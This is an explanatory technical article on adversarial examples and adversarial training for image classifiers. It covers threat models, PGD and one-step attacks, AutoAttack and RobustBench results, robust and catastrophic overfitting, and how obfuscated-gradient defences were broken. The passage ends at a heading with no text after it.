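# Adversarial training for image classifiers: how it works, what it costs in accuracy, and the limits of a fixed model

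## Adversarial examples and how defences are measured

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Classifiers can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still mislabel almost every picture that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. In adversarial training, the developer produces adversarial examples while the model is learning and trains it to label them correctly. This makes models much harder to fool, but they make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Researchers still disagree about how much of this loss of accuracy is avoidable, and about whether a model that stays the same after training can resist attackers who keep changing their methods.

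### Scores, loss and gradient

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. They run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. A neural network turns this list, written x, into one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer. A standard formula converts the scores z into probabilities: the probability of class i is e raised to the power zᵢ, divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes.

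The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on one picture. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This loss is close to 0 when p is close to 1, about 0.7 when p is one half, and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. During training, an algorithm computes how the loss would change if each of the network's weights moved a little, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

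An attacker can use the same calculus to raise the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL. It has one number for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value increased slightly. The calculation takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

### The discovery

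Computer security researchers came to the problem through spam filters and malware detectors, which attackers had always tried to evade. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, started from a malicious sample and followed the gradient of the classifier's score towards "legitimate". If the sample moved more than a set distance from the original, they moved it back to the edge of the allowed region. They illustrated the attack on handwritten digits and then easily evaded detectors of malicious PDF files. They also considered an attacker who cannot see the trained model and so trains a substitute on similar data and attacks that.

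Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They chose a wrong label for a picture and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a varied set of pictures correctly, but labelled them as ostriches after changes that were hard to see.

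Random noise does much less harm than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. A network of a different size also misclassified 20.3% of the adversarial examples built against one small network, but made no errors on images with somewhat larger random noise. Networks trained on separate halves of the data shared many of their mistakes too, so the weakness could not be an accident of one training run.

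A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of adversarial examples and an attack that needs only one gradient. Both depend on a precise definition of a small change.

### Threat models and budgets

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker is allowed to do. An attacker who can replace the whole image, for example, will always succeed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, one particular wrong answer.

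For images, the attacker's capability is usually given as a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed under a stated norm. Most work uses one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance in a space with one dimension for each pixel value.

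The norms allow different attacks. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the picture at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the full range. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 limits the overall size of the change, so the attacker can move a single value by half its range or move all 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour picture by just over two steps each. Changing every value in such a picture by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is a milder test at this size.

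A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the white-box case, following a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows its design. A defender may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each input, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

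Norm budgets are a crude model of real attackers, who may rotate an object or put a sticker on it. Carlini and colleagues accept this but defend keeping the budgets because they make robustness well defined, and because a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly also fail against less restricted attackers. Passing such a test does not show that a model would withstand those attackers.

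### The test images and the two accuracies

Most of the evidence on adversarial training comes from three collections of labelled pictures. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, with only 500 training pictures in each. ImageNet is much bigger, with more than 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). It is the basis of the competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for both CIFAR collections and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

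Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is ideally the share that it classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly.

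That count is an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed on images where this one failed. A published figure can therefore fall later but cannot rise unless the model changes. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving, for particular images, that no allowed change can alter the model's answer, but this bound is often far below the true value. From here on, robust accuracy means the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

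The two accuracies can be very far apart. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues provide a model list with their software that includes one standard model, meaning a classifier trained without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 94.78% and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0.00%.

### Why tiny changes add up

The explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed is easiest to see in a linear classifier for two classes. It multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and answers according to whether the total score is positive or negative. If the attacker adds a change δᵢ to each value, the score shifts by the sum of wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget each δᵢ must lie between −ε and ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker sets δᵢ to +ε where the weight is positive and to −ε where it is negative. Every pixel value then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the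 total shift is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

For a CIFAR-sized picture with 3,072 values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score shifts by 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. The attacker can flip the answer on any picture whose score lies within 0.96 of the boundary without visibly changing any pixel. The shift grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, while the largest change to any one of them stays the same.

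Random noise is weak for the same reason. If the attacker picks the sign of each change at random and every weight has size 0.01, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than in the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, and 99% after the worst-case change with ε = 0.25. That budget is large, but it suits MNIST because the images are nearly pure black and white.

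Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the linear explanation of adversarial examples to hold, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. Later measurements suggest that this explanation is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an ordinary image to its adversarial version crosses many linear pieces of the network's function, whereas the explanation assumes only one. Small changes still add up within each piece, but the slope changes from one piece to the next, which affects how one builds an attack.

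### Attacks with one step and with many

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the loss as if it were linear around the picture. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the model's weights and y for the correct label. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this single step made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

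Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the picture to the nearest point inside the budget. For ℓ∞ this just means clipping. Take a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. The value may go to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and there the projection holds it. If the gradient for that value changes sign at 104, the next step takes it back down, a correction that the one-step attack cannot make. For an ℓ2 budget the attacker steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε whenever it has grown too long. The attacker often begins from a random point inside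 the budget and repeats the whole run from several such points.

Mądry and colleagues, who also use PGD to produce the images for adversarial training, tested whether its starting point matters. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The loss rose quickly and then levelled off, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

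That was too optimistic as a general rule for evaluating models. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. If a network's scores are very large, the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to step in. One CIFAR-10 model in their study kept 79.67% accuracy against a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% once they added attacks without this weakness.

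### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The step starts at twice the budget. The algorithm halves it at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled, and then resumes from the best point found.
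- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same procedure with a different loss. In its basic form, this loss takes the gap between the correct class's score and the best rival's, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand leaves the ratio unchanged, so large scores no longer hide the gradient. The attack aims in turn at nine wrong classes.
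- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary into a chosen wrong class, again for nine classes.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box attack. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries, and it uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In the standard test, each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. Croce and colleagues demonstrated this on 50 CIFAR-10 images, using just two of the four attacks. The model classified 46 images correctly before any attack. APGD-CE fooled it on 19 of those and APGD-DLR on one more, leaving 26 correct, or 52% of the 50. Plain PGD had left 58% correct on the same images.

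Croce and Hein ran the full set of AutoAttack attacks on 49 published models that don't use randomness. In all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

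RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Each entry lists the model's clean accuracy, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved, the network's architecture, where the work appeared, and whether the developers used extra training data. The leaderboard includes both robust accuracies because they can differ. On the CIFAR-10 list, the MeanSparse model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defence, reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. MeanSparse now ranks below a model that scores 73.71% on both measures.

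The leaderboard also flags models for which AutoAttack may have been too weak. If Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, fools a model on noticeably more images than the gradient attacks did, the model's gradients are probably unreliable. Croce and colleagues found this in a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack from 30 random points lowered it to 7.40%.

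Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard's four main lists and averaged their scores:

| Images and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

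These figures cover only classifiers whose gradients are generally not zero, that involve no randomness, and that do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying an image. Croce and colleagues set these rules for RobustBench because models that break them often defeat standard attacks without being any harder to fool, and no standard test measures their robustness reliably. The ban on optimisation excludes several defences that adapt to each input.

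## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training runs an attack at each training step and updates the model on images altered to make the current model misclassify them. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues gave the method a general form, and most later versions start from it.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues state the goal of training in one formula:

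min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the formula, L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss of a model with weights θ on the altered image x + δ, whose correct label is y. S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, such as every δ with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 8/255. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on this image with an allowed change. E is the average over all images and labels, which developers estimate from the training set. For the outer minimum, developers look for the weights that make the average worst-case loss as small as possible. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

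Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about them from 1939 onwards. The formula is useful because a low value guarantees robustness. If the worst-case cross-entropy loss on an image is below about 0.69, the model gives the correct class more than half the probability under every allowed change, so no attack within the budget can succeed. The true maximum is impractical to compute for a large network, so training uses an attack to approximate it.

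### One training iteration

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven PGD steps of size 2. One iteration with these settings has four stages:

1. The program draws a batch of training images, usually between a hundred and a few thousand.
2. It adds a random number between −8 and 8 to every pixel value, so that the attack starts at a random point inside the budget.
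3. From there it takes the seven PGD steps, which raise the loss on each image, without changing the weights.
4. It computes the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, takes one step that lowers this loss, and discards the altered images.

The last stage doesn't use the original images. The developer can't prepare the altered images in advance, because images that fool the model now may not fool it after a few hundred more updates. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack only once each time an image came up, since the image would get a new random start the next time.

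Recent work builds on this loop. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255, a running average of the weights, extra images from generative models, and the TRADES loss, which balances performance on ordinary and altered images.

### Danskin's theorem and a worked update

The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, although the attack would have produced a different image for different weights. One might expect to need the derivative of the whole attack. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this is unnecessary. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image, and suppose that exactly one change, δ*, produces it. If the loss is smooth in the weights, then

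∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y),

where both gradients are with respect to θ and δ* stays fixed. A small change in the weights may shift the worst-case input slightly, but the loss is already at its maximum there, so the shift makes almost no difference.

A linear classifier with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, the weights are (2, −1), the input is (0.3, 0.2) and the correct label is +1. The score is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is positive, so the classification is correct. For a score s and label +1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), so the attacker raises the loss by lowering the score. With ε = 0.1, the worst change lowers the first input and raises the second, giving (0.2, 0.3). The score falls to 0.1 and the loss rises to 0.644.

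The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is −1/(1 + e⁰·¹), or −0.475, times the altered input. With a learning rate of 1, the update adds 0.475 × (0.2, 0.3) to the weights, which become about (2.095, −0.857). The clean score is now 0.457. The attacker can lower the score by up to 0.1 × (2.095 + 0.857), or 0.295, so the worst-case score is about 0.16 and the loss is 0.616.

An ordinary update on the unaltered input would have produced the weights (2.120, −0.920), with a clean score of 0.452 and a worst-case score of 0.148. It would have increased the sum of the absolute weights from 3 to 3.04, while the adversarial update reduced it to 2.95. The most an ℓ∞ attacker can change a linear model's score is proportional to this sum.

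In this example one step finds the exact worst case, but in a neural network PGD finds only a good candidate. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges. Mądry and colleagues offer a weaker argument. If PGD stops at a local maximum, that point is the true maximum of some smaller region inside the budget, and the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. The argument does not show that the update helps against changes elsewhere in the budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which a poor candidate stops training, because the gradient at that point is zero and the weights do not change.

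If several changes to an input are equally bad, finding one exact worst case may not be enough to lower the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to Mądry and colleagues' conclusion that the gradient at any one of them provides a direction that lowers this loss. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is (1, 2) at one worst-case input and (1, −2) at another. A step in the direction (−1, −2) lowers the loss at the first input but raises it at the second, at a rate of −1 + 4 = 3, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step in the direction (−1, 0) would lower the loss at both.

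Latorre and colleagues based a training method on the corrected reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, it was more stable than PGD training and gained robustness faster early in training. PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two very common components, and they write that current theory cannot explain why. The evidence for the standard update is therefore mostly experimental. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on adversarial versions of the training images fell steadily.

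### What Mądry and colleagues achieved

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a small network that reached 99.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training. The one-step attack with ε = 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. After adversarial training with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01, clean accuracy was 98.8%. The network classified 93.2% of the digits correctly against one 40-step run of PGD, and 89.3% against 100-step runs from 20 random starts.

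Mądry and colleagues could see part of how the MNIST network resisted attacks. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. These filters passed on a pixel's value only if it was above a threshold, which removed small changes to dark pixels. When they built such features into a network by hand instead of training it adversarially, PGD fooled it on every test image.

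CIFAR-10 was much harder. Mądry and colleagues trained two networks, one with layers ten times as wide as the other, in three ways. The last column gives accuracy against 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Network | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step adversarial | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
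| One-step adversarial | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD adversarial | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised robust accuracy on the wide network from 3.5% to 45.8%. Attacks made without access to the model were less effective. The network correctly classified 64.2% of PGD images made with a separately trained copy of itself, and 86.0% of those made with an ordinary network.

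Under PGD training, the wider network gained 7.9 percentage points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues give a geometric explanation for why robust networks need to be larger. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes of allowed changes around the data points, which can require a much more complicated boundary than separating the points alone. Some of their smallest MNIST networks were accurate after ordinary training but gave every digit the same label after PGD training.

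Width had a far larger effect on the training images. The average loss on adversarial training images was 1.11 for the simple network and 0.0218 for the wide one, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct class. On test images, the wide network was only 50.0% accurate against the same seven-step attack. Much of its robustness therefore did not carry over to new images.

### Robust overfitting

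Overfitting means that a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. In ordinary deep learning it does surprisingly little harm, and developers often train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that training this long harms adversarially trained models.

"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy throughout training, using ten steps of PGD. Robust accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on adversarial training images kept falling. Robust accuracy also fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet with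 a budget of 4/255. The decline was smaller for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, from 71.6% to 68.9%.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, or to save copies of the model during training and keep the one with the best robust accuracy on images set aside for this purpose. Rice and colleagues tried smoother learning-rate schedules, different network sizes, penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training images, but none clearly beat early stopping. Adding unlabelled images was a partial exception. It produced better models at some points in training, but the results varied widely.

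Their finding also cast doubt on earlier progress. PGD training with early stopping reached a robust accuracy of 56.8%, about the same as the 56.6% reported for TRADES, which researchers had considered a substantial advance over PGD training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They chose the best copies of these models by their scores on the test images, so the peak figures for both methods are slightly inflated.

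Averaging the weights during training also improves robustness. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) used PGD to train the same network with and without averaging, each time keeping the copy that did best on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.35% to 82.36%.

### The cost of an update

An ordinary update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and an attack with N steps adds N more of each. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, therefore estimate that adversarial training takes about N times as much compute as ordinary training. Each attack step takes somewhat less compute than a full training pass because it does not need gradients for the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that an iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much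 compute as an ordinary one.

"Free" adversarial training, a method from 2019, saves computation by getting two gradients from each backward pass, one to update the image and one to update the weights. It repeats this several times on each batch and reduces the number of epochs to compensate. The image changes carry over from one batch to the next.

Wong and colleagues returned to the one-step attack, which makes an epoch take about as much computation as two ordinary ones. Earlier researchers had dismissed it because models trained with it failed against PGD (the 0.0% entries in the table above). Wong and colleagues started the attack from a random point in the budget. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, this small change raised accuracy against 50-step PGD from 0.00% to 44.01%. Increasing the step size from 8/255 to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%.

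One-step adversarial training brought a CIFAR-10 model to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes. The public code of Mądry and colleagues took more than 80 hours on the same hardware, but most of the speedup came from a faster learning-rate schedule, lower-precision arithmetic and a different network. With those changes, PGD training also reached 45%, in about 17 minutes. Using a single step made training almost three times faster again. On ImageNet with ε = 2/255, one-step training took 12 hours and "free" training took 52, for nearly the same robust accuracy of about 43%.

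Wong and colleagues concluded that one-step training was as effective as PGD training. Their evidence was strongest on MNIST, where they used an exact verification method on small networks. At ε = 0.1, the method proved 96.8% of the test digits safe for the one-step model and 96.7% for the PGD model. On CIFAR-10, their accelerated PGD training reached 50.69% in 69 minutes, while the best one-step model scored 4.6 points lower after 12 minutes of training.

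### Catastrophic overfitting

In one-step training, accuracy against PGD can fall to almost zero within an epoch or so, even on the training images, while accuracy against the one-step attack rises. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from the slow decline that Rice and colleagues found, in which the model stays robust to PGD on its training images.

The one-step attack without a random start moves every pixel value by exactly ε. The model can therefore lower its training loss by becoming accurate at those points and distorting the loss surface everywhere else. This explains how Mądry and colleagues' wide network could correctly classify 95.1% of one-step adversarial examples and 90.3% of ordinary images, but none of the PGD examples. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined a collapsed model trained with ε = 8/255. It was accurate on one-step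 changes of size 6/255 but did much worse on changes of only 2/255.

Researchers have disagreed about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it gives the model more varied examples, covering the whole budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this with a modified form of ten-step PGD training. The modified form had a robust accuracy of 50.64%, against 50.48% for the usual form, and the paper concluded that variety was not crucial. It argues instead that a random start helps by making the average change smaller. The one-step attack assumes that the loss is nearly linear, and this assumption is more accurate for small changes.

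With a random start and a step of ε, the typical length of the whole change is about 82% of the maximum. If a pixel value starts at random between −ε and ε, moves up by ε and stops at the edge of the budget, half of all values end at the edge and the rest fall evenly between 0 and ε. With a step of 2ε, every value reaches the edge and the length is again 100% of the maximum. When Wong and colleagues tried this step size, 16/255, robust accuracy went back to 0.00% despite the random start.

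A random start only delays the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 on CIFAR-10 in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022). *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that the important factor is recovery from collapse. The researchers trained one model without a random start and ran a few batches of PGD training whenever it collapsed. It collapsed several times but recovered each time and ended up robust, while a model trained with only a random start failed for good after about 15,000 batches.

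Later methods are designed to prevent the collapse by adding more noise, starting from changes that worked earlier in training, or penalising differences between gradients at nearby points. Teymourian and colleagues found a warning sign that takes almost no extra computation. They compare the direction of the image gradient before and after the attack step, and training already produces both gradients. In one run, the agreement between the two directions began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies against one-step and PGD attacks visibly separated. Their method, SORA, takes smaller attack steps when the agreement falls and varies the step size from pixel to pixel.

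On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest permitted step for nearly all of training, so it had little to correct. Its benefit was clearer on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, where it finished with 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM and AAER, two earlier methods designed to prevent collapse, finished below 2%. Teymourian and colleagues kept each method's settings the same across all datasets, which favours a method that adjusts itself. They also searched for better settings for several competitors, but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

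### What fast methods save now

Published comparisons of fast methods are hard to interpret because researchers use different networks, training lengths and data. Pan and Yao put more than twenty methods into one program and trained the same network with each for 100 epochs, three times over. These are some of their averages on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
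| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 minutes |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 minutes |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64% | 30 minutes |
| One step, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| One step, no random start | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 minutes |

The plain one-step method scores well above zero here because Pan and Yao kept the best copy of the model from each run, which was often one saved before the model collapsed. LIET, a one-step method from 2025 that removes label information during training to prevent collapse, came within half a point of PGD training and took 37% as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, LIET scored 19.88% against 19.77% for PGD and took 40% as long.

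Other fast methods were much less reliable. NuAT, which penalises inconsistent answers on slightly changed versions of each image, was the best one-step method on CIFAR-10 but scored only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where PGD training reached 26.90%. ELLE's CIFAR-10 scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs. Fast methods can also need more memory. FGSM-PGI, which reuses image changes from earlier in training, needed 18.57 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, about four times as much as PGD training.

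For large networks, memory can be a tighter limit than computation. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) started with image models that already worked well on ordinary pictures and updated only the weights with the largest gradients. In one model, 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. On that model, their method gave higher robust accuracy than updating every weight, under all four attacks they tried. The method saves memory because the program stores training information for far fewer weights, but it does not reduce computation, since each update still needs the attack and a full backward pass.

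## Why adversarial training became the main defence

Adversarial training is slow and lowers clean accuracy, so researchers have spent years looking for something better. Many alternatives were first published with higher robust accuracy than adversarial training. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. The robust accuracy of adversarial training barely changed under the same kind of testing.

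### How a defence can hide its gradients

A developer can remove the gradient that PGD follows without correcting any of the model's mistakes. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the picture to the classifier. Rounding usually erases a very small change to a value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. An attacker can still do harm, because raising a value from 100 to 105 raises the rounded value from 96 to 112, a bigger change than the attacker made.

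Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this effect obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They found several forms of it and developed an attack for each. One attack, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, works on defences that include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the defence as normal on the forward pass but replaces that step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. For rounding, the attacker can treat the output as equal to the input. Each gradient is then slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still finds adversarial examples.

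Randomness also hides gradients. If a defence resizes each picture by a random amount, the gradient is different every time, and a step that works for one size may fail for the next. The attacker can instead follow the gradient averaged over many random draws. Other defences run a network repeatedly on its own output before classifying the result. The gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous as it passes back through all those repetitions. The attacker can avoid this by searching only among pictures that the repeated process would leave unchanged, because the process can then be left out of the calculation.

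Developers can often spot hidden gradients in their own test results. One sign is that a one-step attack beats PGD, or that an attacker who sees only the outputs beats one who has the weights. Another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses. Hidden gradients are also likely if a larger perturbation budget doesn't make attacks more successful, or if attacks with an unlimited budget sometimes fail.

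### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted for ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the methods relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two methods were the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant called cascade adversarial training.

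The table compares the accuracy under attack that developers reported with the accuracy that Athalye and colleagues measured. The attack budget is about 8/255, except for input transformations, where it is a small ℓ2 distance.

| Defence | Images | Reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
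| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers wanted to make the network less linear, because Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to linearity. They combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy, far above what adversarial training had achieved alone. Their results already included one warning sign, since adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy further, to 67%. A later attack reduced it to 30%, well below the figure for adversarial training without the encoding. The developers had trained the model against an attack that rarely found its weaknesses, so the training did not make it resistant to a stronger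 one.

PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary pictures look like, to replace each input with a similar but more probable picture. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness. The developers of the random resizing defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Averaging gradients over the random sizes made it practical, and accuracy fell to zero even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Defense-GAN partly survived, keeping 55% accuracy on the simple MNIST digits.

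The attacks succeeded against PGD training on some images but did not disprove any of Mądry and colleagues' claims. Athalye and colleagues note that the original tests of PGD training had already covered every warning sign on their list. They could not disprove the claims for cascade training either, but those claims were much weaker. Cascade training kept about 15% accuracy at roughly half the usual budget, compared with over 70% for PGD training.

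### Thirteen more defences

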